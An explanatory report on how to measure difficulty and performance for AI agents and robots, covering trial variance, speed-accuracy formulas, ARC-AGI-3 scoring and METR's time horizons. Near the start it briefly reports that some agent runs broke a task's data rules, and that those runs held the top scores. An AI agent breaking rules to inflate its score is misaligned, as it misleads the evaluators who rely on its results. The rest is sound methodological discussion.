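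The main study ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each. The median pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. With three runs of each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

Choosing the best of several attempts takes far fewer runs than ranking agents. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used a separate set of flights to pick the best of three attempts, the median score on the unseen flights was 0.0081 higher than for a single attempt. That gain is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst pairings, so a team with a budget for three runs would do better to keep the best result than to look for the best agent.

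Before choosing, they discarded attempts that broke the task's data rules. Only 10 of the 312 runs broke them, but those ten included the seven highest scores. Without that check, choosing the best attempt would have favoured runs that broke the rules. An evaluator who rated the task by its best run would have had the same problem.

### Dividing trials between layouts and repeats

An evaluator with time for 40 trials can spread them over 40 layouts, repeat ten layouts four times each or choose something in between. With L layouts and m trials on each, the variance of the estimated success rate is

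(variation between layouts + variation within layouts / m) / L.

With ten layouts and four trials each, the standard error for C is √(0.25/40), or about 0.08. For D it is √(0.25/10), or about 0.16, because the three repeats on each layout add no information. More trials on the same ten layouts would improve the estimate for C but not for D, which needs more layouts.

With 40 layouts and one trial on each, the standard error is 0.08 for both tasks. So a new layout is always at least as useful as a repeat for estimating the average. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves this for repeated answers from language models. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for coding agents, where the "layouts" are versions of a task with the same meaning. A program can generate these versions, so new ones may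 be easy to produce.

Physical layouts take time to set up. *Realized versus Population Reliability* also gives the best number of trials per layout when each new one has a fixed cost:

m = √( (cost of a layout / cost of a trial) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

Suppose arranging the clutter takes 20 minutes, each trial takes 5 minutes and ρ is 0.5. The formula gives √(4 × 1), or two trials per layout. If ρ is 0.1, it gives six. When ρ is 0.5, running one or four trials per layout instead of two increases the standard error by only about 5% for the same total time.

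One trial per layout can't distinguish C from D, because in both cases the log would show successes on about half the layouts. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has 24 tasks, each run once in each main condition, and acknowledges that its results don't measure how much repeated runs would vary.

Two trials per layout can be enough to detect a difference as large as this one. The two results always agree at D but agree only half the time at C, so the chance that they agree on all of ten layouts at C is about 0.1%. With 40 trials, a reasonable plan is to run 20 layouts twice each. The standard error for D would be 0.11 rather than 0.08, but the evaluator would learn whether retrying helps.

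The case for new layouts applies when the evaluator wants to know how the agent will do on layouts outside the test. When two agents are compared on the same fixed tasks, much of the difference between tasks cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared many pairs of language models this way and found that randomness in the models' answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. Repeating the same tasks is then worthwhile, but the result doesn't prove how the agents would compare on other tasks.

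### When completion times vary

Completion times also vary between trials, and the variation is usually lopsided. The robot can't finish faster than the reference time, but it can take much longer. Suppose it completes nine trials of task A in 16 seconds each and drops the object in the tenth, which takes 56 seconds. The mean is still 20 seconds, but the median is 16.

The right figure depends on the purpose. A warehouse manager who wants to know how long 1,000 fetches will take needs the mean, because the total is 1,000 times the mean. Someone who waits for a single object will usually wait 16 seconds. If the object has to arrive within 30 seconds, the evaluator should instead report that one trial in ten was too slow.

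If completion times are log-normal, the mean is exp(s²/2) times the median, where s is the standard deviation of the times' natural logarithms. The mean is 13% longer than the median when s is 0.5, and 65% longer when s is 1. If two tasks have the same median, the one with more variable times will therefore look harder when they are compared by mean.

Small tests often include no slow trials. If one trial in 20 takes 200 seconds and the others take 20, the true mean is 29 seconds. About 60% of tests with ten trials would contain no slow trial and have a mean of 20 seconds. The median has less sampling error, but it would be 20 seconds even if a third of the trials were slow.

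Repeating trials from the same layout helps explain slow trials as well as failures. If the slow trials all come from one layout, that layout is probably the cause. If one layout gives both fast and slow trials, the evaluator should look at what the robot did differently.

### Best runs, average runs and difficulty for people

Game designers who use agents to predict how hard a level will be for people have to choose which runs to use. In an early attempt, described in *Estimating Player Completion Rate in Mobile Puzzle Games Using Reinforcement Learning*, Kristensen, Valdivia and Burelli (2023) trained agents by trial and error to play the game Lily's Garden. They counted the moves each agent needed to finish a level and compared these counts with the completion rates of about 900,000 players.

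The players had a limited number of moves per level, but the agents had no limit. For each level, Kristensen and colleagues took the agent's fastest runs and divided the number of moves in the slowest of those by the players' limit. They tried different cut-offs for the fastest runs, and the resulting order of levels matched the players' completion rates best when they used only the fastest 5%.

They suggest that the long tail of slow runs causes this. The longer a game lasts, the more its length depends on luck, while the fastest runs stay close to the minimum number of moves the level requires. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They tested the agents on about 30 levels and chose the 5% cut-off after seeing those results, so the cut-off might not work as well elsewhere.

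The agent that needed the fewest moves also matched people's results less well than an agent that moved at random, possibly because the stronger agent had memorised some levels and was still learning others. In a later study of puzzle levels, *Difficulty Modelling in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2024), predictions of players' attempts beat a simple overall average only when they used data from an agent. But that agent played better than most people, so its results barely distinguished easy levels from medium ones, the same ceiling effect that makes A and B tie at 100%.

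These results concern difficulty for people. An evaluator rating difficulty for the agent shouldn't use only the fastest 5% of runs, because that leaves out nearly everything that goes wrong, just as dropping failed trials does.

### When the average is enough

The extra trials aren't always worth running. Suppose a warehouse robot meets a new layout on every fetch, gets one attempt at each, and all failures are equally bad. Over 1,000 fetches, it would succeed about 500 times at either C or D, with a standard deviation of about 16. The two tasks are equally hard for this purpose, and the manager needs only the mean success rate. Likewise, the mean completion time is enough if only the total working time matters.

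The average is not enough when the same layout repeats, when the robot can retry, or when failures are more serious in some places than in others. In a home where the furniture never moves, a robot with D's pattern of failures would either fetch the cup every day or never fetch it.

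## Combining success and time in one rating

Task A is easier than B or C because the robot's success rate and completion time on A are at least as good as on either of them. To rank B and C, someone has to decide how many seconds a failure is worth.

An evaluator who reports success rate and completion time separately lets readers decide how to weigh them. This is usually better for a published table, because readers want different things from the agent. But a trainer choosing the next task needs a single ranking, as does a benchmark that sorts its leaderboard by one column. Researchers in several fields have had the same problem, and their formulas score failures very differently.

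### Five formulas

In the table, p is the success rate, s is the mean time of successful trials and T is the timeout of 300 seconds.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse efficiency | s / p | 20 s | 120 s | 40 s |
| Expected time to success | time spent on all trials / successes | 20 s | 120 s | 320 s |
| Penalised average runtime (PAR10) | mean time, with each failure counted as 10T | 20 s | 120 s | 1,510 s |
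| Time to solution at 99% confidence | T × ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p), but at least T | 300 s | 300 s | 1,993 s |
| Throughput | successes per hour of running | 180 | 30 | 11 |

B is the hardest task by inverse efficiency, and C is the hardest by the other four.

Inverse efficiency comes from experimental psychology, where James Townsend and Gregory Ashby proposed it in 1978. A person who averages 652 milliseconds on correct answers and makes errors 5% of the time scores 652/0.95 = 686 milliseconds. Dividing by p adds the time of an average success for each failure. That is reasonable when someone presses one of two keys, because a wrong press usually takes about as long as a right one. At C, it counts each failure as 20 seconds, although the robot spends 300.

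Inverse efficiency, like the mean time of successful trials, can get worse when the agent improves. If one of the five failures at C became a success after 290 seconds, inverse efficiency would rise from 40 to 108 seconds.

Expected time to success is a standard measure in black-box optimisation, where an algorithm searches for a good input to a function by trying inputs and observing the results. Researchers there usually count function evaluations instead of seconds. If every trial has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the agent fails (1 − p)/p times on average before it succeeds. With f as the mean time of a failed trial,

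expected time to success = s + f × (1 − p)/p.

At C, the robot on average fails once before each success, so the result is 20 + 300 = 320 seconds. If the agent never succeeds, the formula divides by zero and gives no rating.

PAR10 comes from research on solvers, which are programs for hard logic and planning problems. It is the mean time over all trials, with each failure counted as ten times the timeout. For C, that gives (20 + 3,000)/2 = 1,510 seconds. The factor of ten is a convention, and competitions for logic solvers have also used a factor of two. PAR10 is still defined when every trial fails, but here it is then always 3,000 seconds, so all the tasks that the robot can't do get the same rating.

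The large penalty makes PAR10 behave almost like a success rate with time as a tie-breaker. If two tasks have the same timeout and their success rates differ by more than 10 percentage points, the task with the higher success rate always has the better PAR10, even if its successes come just before the timeout and the other task's come almost immediately.

Time to solution is common in research on quantum annealers, machines that search for good solutions to optimisation problems. Each run takes a fixed time and finds the best solution with probability p, so people repeat the run. The chance of at least one success in R runs is 1 − (1 − p)^R. Setting this to 99% gives R = ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p), which is about 6.64 runs when p is 50%. A and B tie at 300 seconds because the formula assumes that every run lasts the full time. A robot can stop when it succeeds, so in 99% of cases at C it would need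 at most six failures and a success, or 1,820 seconds.

Users of annealers often choose the run length that minimizes the time to solution. With runs of 20 seconds for A and C and 120 seconds for B, the time to solution is 20 seconds for A, 120 for B and 133 for C, so C rates only slightly harder than B.

Throughput is a common measure in robotics, where an owner wants to know, for example, how many shirts a machine folds in an hour. If no time passes between trials, hourly throughput is 3,600 divided by the expected time to success in seconds, so the two measures rank tasks in the same order of difficulty.

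### Why B and C change places

At C there is one failure for every success. If each failure counts as f seconds, C takes 20 + f seconds per success, which equals B's 120 seconds when f is 100. Inverse efficiency counts a failure as 20 seconds, so C comes out easier than B. Expected time to success counts the 300 seconds the robot actually spent, so C comes out harder. PAR10 averages over trials rather than successes, which raises the break-even value of f to 220, but it counts each failure as 3,000 seconds, so C again comes out harder.

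The evaluator could reverse the order by stopping trials at C after 60 seconds, without changing the robot or the clutter. Every success at C takes 20 seconds, so the shorter limit would lose none of them. Ten trials would then take 5 × 20 + 5 × 60 = 400 seconds for five successes, or 80 seconds per success, which is less than B's 120. The robot would be no better at C, but its failed trials would end sooner.

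Expected time to success therefore depends on both the task and the rule for when to give up. An evaluator could calculate it for several time limits and report the shortest expected time for each task. The evaluator should choose the limit using one set of trials and calculate the rating using another, because a limit chosen on the same trials will partly reflect chance variation in them.

A failure can also have consequences beyond the time it takes. If the robot breaks a cup in each failed trial at C and someone needs ten minutes to clean up, the total time per success is 20 + 300 + 600 = 920 seconds. None of the five formulas includes these consequences unless the evaluator adds them, and they may matter more than the choice of formula.

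Ten trials also leave a lot of uncertainty. The exact interval for C's success rate is 19% to 81%, which corresponds to an expected time to success of about 90 to 1,300 seconds. B's ten successes are compatible with a rate as low as 69%, which would give about 255 seconds if failures ran to the timeout. The data therefore don't rule out a longer expected time for B than for C, even though the table lists 120 seconds for B and 320 for C.

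### Distance and retries

B is still six times as hard as A when rated by expected time to success instead of raw completion time. Combining time with success doesn't remove the distance confound, because neither number measures how far away the object is. Dividing expected time to success by the reference time gives 1.33 for A, 1.2 for B and 21.3 for C. B is now slightly easier than A, and C is much harder than both.

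Slow driving accounts for 1.33 of C's ratio, the same as at A, and the one failure per success adds 300/15 = 20. On a cluttered task as far away as B, one failure per success would add only 300/100 = 3. Using the same timeout for every task therefore makes failures look much worse on short tasks than on long ones. Setting each task's timeout to the same multiple of its reference time, say ten times, would avoid this.

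C and D have the same expected time to success, 320 seconds, but this measure assumes that a robot that fails can try again with the same chance of success. That holds for C but not for D, where the robot succeeds in 20 seconds on half the layouts and never succeeds on the other half. Time to solution makes the same assumption, so it puts the chance of at least one success in seven runs at 99%. If all seven runs use one randomly chosen layout of D, the chance is still 50%.

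The figure of 320 seconds would be correct for D if the robot moved on to a new layout after every failure, as it might when picking parts from a conveyor. PAR10 is calculated without assuming a retry, so its value of 1,510 seconds describes C and D equally well if the robot makes only one attempt from each layout.

### What psychologists found wrong with inverse efficiency

Psychologists have used inverse efficiency for decades, so they know more about its problems than people who test agents do. In *Combining Speed and Accuracy in Cognitive Psychology*, Bruyer and Brysbaert (2011) reanalysed existing experiments with it, hoping it would summarise the results better than separate times and errors.

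In one experiment, participants had to name the emotion on faces that blended an emotional expression with a neutral one. Correct answers were slowest when the face showed 30% emotion and got faster below that, so judging by time alone, the faintest expressions looked easier. But people also made many more mistakes on those faces. Inverse efficiency, which combines time and accuracy, kept rising as the emotion faded to 10%, the faintest level tested, as one would expect if fainter expressions are harder to recognise.

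Inverse efficiency did worse in a much larger dataset, in which 975 people decided whether strings of letters were French words. Rare words take longer to recognise and cause more errors, so a good combined measure should show a clear effect of word frequency. Frequency explained 33% of the variation between words in response time but only 12% in inverse efficiency. Response times never exceeded 1,500 milliseconds, while some words had inverse efficiency scores above 15,000. The two measures did equally well only on words that people got right at least 90% of the time.

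Bruyer and Brysbaert conclude that inverse efficiency is best avoided when the success rate is below 90%. A low success rate leaves few successes from which to estimate the time, some of those successes may be lucky guesses, and dividing by a small p magnifies any estimation error. With 20 questions, two extra mistakes can lower the success rate from 20% to 10% and so double the score. Bruyer and Brysbaert also recommend calculating times and error rates separately, even when inverse efficiency seems safe to use.

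By this standard, C's 50% success rate makes inverse efficiency unsuitable for it. Many agent benchmarks contain tasks with much lower rates.

A combined score can still show something that time alone misses. *Combining Reaction Time and Accuracy* reanalysed two studies of how people switch between tasks and reports a strong relationship between switching ability and working memory that did not appear when researchers scored switching by reaction time alone. This supports including errors in the analysis, but not any particular formula.

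Psychologists have since proposed several alternatives. The rate correct score divides the number of correct answers by the time spent on all answers, so it is the same as throughput. In later comparisons, it sometimes showed strong effects that neither the times nor the errors supported. The linear integrated speed–accuracy score multiplies the error rate by the standard deviation of the times divided by that of the error rates, then adds the mean time. The balanced integration score converts the success rate and the time into standard deviations from their averages, then subtracts the converted time from the converted success rate. It has done best at cancelling out differences in how cautious people are.

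These last two scores set the penalty for a failure from the spread of the data, so a task's rating can depend on which other tasks are included. With only A, B and C in the data, the balanced scores are 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so B and C tie. Adding D changes them to 1.58, −0.73 and −0.42, which makes B harder than C even though the robot's results on both tasks are unchanged.

### One agent at several speeds

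An agent that hurries often makes more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. The same agent can work at different speeds, so a single success rate and completion time may reflect its caution more than the difficulty of the task.

Suppose an engineer gives the fetching robot a cautious setting for cluttered rooms. It now succeeds in eight of ten trials at C, but each success takes 40 seconds, and failures still run to the timeout.

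| Setting at C | Success rate | Time of each success | Inverse efficiency | Expected time to success | PAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 20 s | 40 s | 320 s | 1,510 s |
| Cautious | 80% | 40 s | 50 s | 115 s | 632 s |

Measured by inverse efficiency, C gets harder, but by the other two measures it gets easier. By expected time to success, it becomes slightly easier than B. The clutter is the same under both settings, so none of these changes can come from the task. Townsend and Ashby warned against using inverse efficiency in such cases and recommended it only where slower conditions also have more errors.

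An evaluator can deal with this by testing every task at several settings. If C is harder than A at every setting, caution can't explain the difference. If that is too expensive, the evaluator should at least use the same setting for all tasks and report it. For a language-model agent, the relevant settings include reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model generates before it acts, and any instruction to save time or steps.

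Gemini 3 Flash Preview's results on desktop tasks showed that more thinking doesn't always make an agent slower. It can also make an agent cheaper to run. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 at several levels of reasoning effort. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, shows that raising the effort from medium to maximum in the standard harness increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. The cost of the whole test fell from $48,090 to $26,098 because the model needed fewer actions to finish the games. Maximum effort was better on both score and cost, so choosing between these two settings doesn't require a formula that combines them.

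### The curve of success against time allowed

The curve S(T), the share of trials that succeed within T seconds, gives more information than any single rating. A's curve jumps to 100% at 20 seconds and B's at 120 seconds. C's rises to 50% at 20 seconds and then stays flat until the timeout, so giving the robot more time in one trial doesn't help.

If failed trials run to the deadline, the expected time to success is the area above the curve up to T, divided by S(T). For C, that is 160/0.5 = 320 seconds. Readers can use the curve to calculate PAR10, time to solution and throughput for any deadline they choose. If some trials stop early for unrelated reasons, survival analysis can be used to estimate the curve.

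If one task's curve is never below another's, the first task is at least as easy at every deadline. Expected time to success and PAR10 then never rank it as harder, as long as the deadline is the same and failed trials run until then. Inverse efficiency can rank it as harder, just as it makes C look harder after the extra success at 290 seconds. If the curves cross, as B's and C's do, the evaluator should report that rather than rely on a formula to order the tasks.

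Measuring the time allowed in multiples of the reference time also corrects for distance, as far as a ratio can. B's curve then reaches 100% at 1.2 times the reference time and A's at 1.33, while C's reaches only 50%, also at 1.33. The curves no longer cross, and C is the hardest of the three when the time allowed is at least 1.33 times the reference time.

C and D have the same curve because it doesn't show which layouts failed. The curve also shows only how the agent behaves under the original test's deadline. A robot that has 300 seconds may drive carefully, but it might hurry if told it had only 60. Its success rate at 60 seconds on the curve could therefore be too low or too high for a test with a real 60-second limit.

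For tasks with several stages, the curve can show progress instead of success. The benchmark report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) plots the level each human player has reached against the number of actions taken. A long flat stretch marks where a player got stuck, which a final score wouldn't show.

### Action efficiency in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Time is measured in actions. Reasoning steps and tool calls don't count, so a model can think for an hour before each move without losing points.

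Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. An unfinished level scores zero. (The equation in the technical report caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a score of 1.32, but its text also gives 1.15 as the maximum.)

ARC Prize sets h to the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of players is even. This excludes people who didn't finish the level, so h may be too low for the hardest levels, as with METR's human times.

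The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast it is. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the formula as inspired by SPL, the navigation measure that multiplies success by path efficiency. The main differences are that the formula compares the agent with a typical successful person instead of the shortest possible solution, and that it squares the ratio. Because of the squaring, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% of the points instead of 50%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

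Squaring gives little credit for slow successes. An agent that finishes every level of every game with twice as many actions as people scores 25%. An agent that needs only as many actions as people on the first three levels of each five-level game, then fails the rest, scores 40%. Someone who wanted the games finished would prefer the first agent. The score makes more sense for ARC Prize's purpose of measuring how efficiently an agent learns something new.

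To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has taken five times the human number of actions on a level. A success at that point would earn only (1/5)², or 4%, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible. But the agent has to finish each level to reach the next, so stopping it on level 2 also prevents it from scoring on the later levels, which have most of the weight.

An experiment by Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, suggests that limits on actions and time can affect the score. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with images instead of text grids, and many runs ended at one of these limits. When they allowed 2,000 actions per game and 48 hours instead of 12, the score rose from 47.3 to 51.7.

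When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model on ARC Prize's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

Those scores depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter, a second harness, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. In September, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter but 70.3% in the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

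The 1.15 cap and the limit on game scores prevent one lucky shortcut from dominating the average, but they also create ties at the top. Han and colleagues got a score of 100 on every public game with Claude Opus 5, using their own harness, which lets the model look back at earlier images of the game. They therefore also reported that the model took 7,302 actions in total, 57.4% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. They asked the model to use as few actions as possible, while the prompt in the technical report gives only the goal of winning.

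Four of those games show what the tie hides.

| Game | Human baseline (actions) | Claude Opus 5 (actions) | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lf52 | 1,339 | 1,008 | 0.75 | 100 |
| wa30 | 1,843 | 612 | 0.33 | 100 |
| bp35 | 651 | 521 | 0.80 | 100 |
| m0r0 | 1,107 | 219 | 0.20 | 100 |

The model took more actions on wa30 than on bp35, but relative to the number people needed, bp35 was the hardest of all 25 games and wa30 was one of the easier ones. wa30 takes a lot of actions for anyone, which is the distance confound again. The human baseline corrects for that, but it isn't the shortest solution, so a low ratio of model to human actions could mean that the game was easy for the model or that people found it unusually confusing. Some of the public games may also have been in the model's training data, since they were available before its release.

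The choice of baseline also affects the scores. ARC Prize used to compare agents with the second-best person and cap the level score at 1.0, but it later switched to the median person and raised the cap. If the second-best person finished a level in 8 actions and the median person in 12, an agent that took 16 would score 25% under the old baseline and 56% under the new one.

### Throughput in robot evaluations

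The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses successes per hour as a main measure for its policy π*0.6, which learns from its own practice. On some of the hardest tasks, this training method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

Throughput is the success rate divided by the average length of a trial, so readers can work out how much of a gain in throughput comes from shorter trials. Suppose failures fall from 20% to 10% while throughput doubles. The success rate has risen by a factor of only 90/80 = 1.125, so the average trial must also have become 44% shorter. Part of that reduction could come from fewer long failures rather than faster successes, so the success rate and the times of successful trials are still worth reporting.

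The result depends on what counts as running time. If someone needs a minute to reset the room after each trial, throughput falls from 180 successes per hour to 45 on task A, from 30 to 20 on B, and from 11 to 8 on C. A's throughput is then 2.25 times B's instead of 6 times. A factory manager should include the resets because they take up part of the working day. When rating how hard the tasks are for the robot, it is better to leave resets out and report them separately, unless the robot does the resetting.

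Throughput also rises when a robot gives up sooner on attempts that would fail. If the fetching robot learned to recognise the hopeless layouts of D and stopped after 5 seconds, its throughput would increase from 11 successes per hour to 144, with no change in its success rate. This helps on a conveyor, where another object is always waiting, but a person who wants one particular cup would only learn sooner that the robot can't fetch it.

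An evaluator also cannot compare throughput across tasks of different lengths without correcting for length. Averaging throughput across tasks can overstate how much a robot gets done. A and B have an average throughput of 105 successes per hour, but a robot that alternates between them completes two fetches every 140 seconds, or 51 per hour.

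## Human time as a measure of difficulty for AI agents

The measures so far all require a log of the agent's own trials. But an evaluator can measure human time before running any agent, so forecasters use it to rate tasks that no agent can do yet.

Human time also has a familiar unit. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calls METR's use of human time the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive. Most people have some idea of what a five-hour job involves, but a difficulty of 1.7 on a statistical scale means nothing to someone who doesn't know which agents set the scale. Nguyen and Fithian trace the idea to educational testing, where the Lexile Framework already tied readers' ability scores to something outside the test.

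All this is only useful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents.

### METR's formula

METR predicts the probability p that an AI model completes a task as

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch model. Here log₂ t takes the place of the task's difficulty, and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. The slope averages roughly 0.6 on METR's own tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

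Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.386. The task therefore has to be 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than the horizon, which gives an 80% horizon of 120/2^2.31, or about 24 minutes.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
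| 8 hours | 23% |

The fivefold ratio agrees with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. With natural logarithms and the same slope, the 80% horizon would be 12 minutes, so anyone who publishes a slope should also give the base of the logarithm.

The formula combines the agent's success with a person's time and ignores the agent's own time. Two agents can have the same horizon even if one takes five minutes on a task that takes a person two hours and the other takes two days. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That doesn't mean the model can work for that long or needs to. A user who wants to know how long the agent will take still has to time it.

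The fetching robot shows how human time could misrank tasks. Suppose a person takes 10 seconds to fetch the object at A, 60 seconds at B because it is far away, and 12 seconds at C or D because people reach around clutter easily. By human time, B is by far the hardest task and C is barely harder than A, but the robot never fails at B and fails half its trials at C. No choice of h and β could fit these results, because the formula makes success fall steadily as human time rises. Human time has the same distance confound as the robot's own time, and it also doesn't reflect the clutter, which is a problem only for the robot.

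### Average tasks, random tasks and noisy times

An 80% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. As Moss (2026) points out in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, that success rate can refer either to a task of average difficulty for that length or to a task of that length picked at random.

The second is shorter, because an unusually hard task lowers the average success rate by more than an unusually easy one raises it. Suppose the model with the 120-minute horizon has an 80% chance on a 24-minute task of average difficulty, and that the log-odds of success on 24-minute tasks vary with a standard deviation of 2. Its success rate over all 24-minute tasks is only about 70%. Its success rate on randomly picked tasks would reach 80% at a task length of about 9 minutes. The two 50% horizons would still be the same.

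Moss thinks METR's figure is closer to the first meaning and concludes that its 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian use the second meaning, defining the horizon as an average over tasks of a given length. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a new 24-minute job would want the second, unless they already know how the job compares with others of its length.

Noise in the human times also affects the two horizons differently. It makes success appear to depend less on task length than it does, so the fitted slope is too shallow and the 80% horizon falls too far below the 50% one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for this noise might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the reduction in the 50% horizons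 could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

The correction would change the horizons in the example from 120 and 24 minutes to 84 and 29. The ratio between them would fall from 5 to 2.9, close to the 3.1 expected under a constant failure rate. So some of the evidence against Ord's original half-life model may come from errors in the human times.

The estimates also depend on other choices in the analysis. Correcting a mistake in how METR fitted the curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' less. Treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task would lower them by 10% to 15%. The results became more sensitive to such choices as models began to complete most of the tasks, because few long tasks were left to determine where the curve crosses 50%.

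### Running out of long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the original time-horizon tasks mostly took people 8 hours or less. METR therefore added tasks in January. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. The extra tasks were soon not enough for a precise estimate. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

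On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a larger update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These additions make difficulty harder to estimate. Timing four people on a 100-hour task takes 400 hours of skilled work, and some of them will probably fail, so evaluators are likely to rely on estimates. Even before the update, times for long tasks were more often estimated than measured. With a slope of 0.6, a fourfold error in an expert's estimate changes a predicted success rate of 50% to 23% or 77%.

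No script can decide whether an agent succeeded at the open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The difficulty of these tasks probably depends more on the judgment they require than on their length. If so, a model's horizon on software tasks would poorly predict its performance on them, even when both kinds of task take a person the same time.

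An earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, also reported much lower performance on "messier", less structured tasks. An evaluator could add messiness to the formula as a second predictor, but would first need a way to rate it consistently.

### Where more human time adds little difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data is the most detailed test of METR's assumption. METR's formula treats difficulty as a linear function of log human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, while keeping the idea that each task has one difficulty for all models.

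Their main model treats difficulty as latent, which means that it can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from which models succeed and fail. For AI model j and task i,

P(success) = σ(aⱼ − β·dᵢ),

where aⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is the task's difficulty and β is a slope shared by all models. The difficulty has three parts:

dᵢ = f(log₂ tᵢ) + family effect + task effect.

The function f gives the average difficulty of tasks with a given human time. It can be curved, but it never decreases as human time increases. Many of METR's tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and the family effect allows a whole family to be harder or easier than average for its human time. The task effect does the same for a single task.

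An algorithm fits the model by alternating between two steps. It estimates the difficulties and abilities from the results and the current version of f, then uses the new difficulties to update f. Because the model has separate terms for f, the family effects and the task effects, the fitted model shows both how difficulty rises with human time and how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length.

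Overall, human time predicted difficulty well. But f was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was only slightly harder for the AI models than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, f was close to a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The effect on individual models can be large. With METR's formula and a slope of 0.6, a model with a 4-minute horizon should complete 9% of one-hour tasks, and a model with a 15-minute horizon should complete 23%. But if both horizons fall on a flat stretch, where longer tasks are about as hard as shorter ones, a small difference in ability produces a large difference in horizon. The two models would then have nearly the same success rate at every length.

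Nguyen and Fithian tested their statistical model by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting the model to four and predicting the results on the fifth, then repeating this for each group. Keeping each family in one group matters because a model fitted to nine versions of a task can predict the tenth too easily. Their estimates were more accurate than those from a version of METR's formula on all 12 measures they used. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the two methods gave nearly the same curves.

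The flat stretch therefore matters little for current agents, but there could be another at longer task lengths. METR's tasks in this dataset go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could rise more slowly or more steeply beyond that. This could happen with the much longer tasks in the November update. If f were flat between 50 and 500 hours, a slightly better model could appear to have a horizon ten times as long.

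### Scores that reproduce METR's horizons

The fitted model also gives each AI model an ability score, aⱼ, which isn't in minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores to fit METR's plot, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons and explained 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of those horizons. The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model did.

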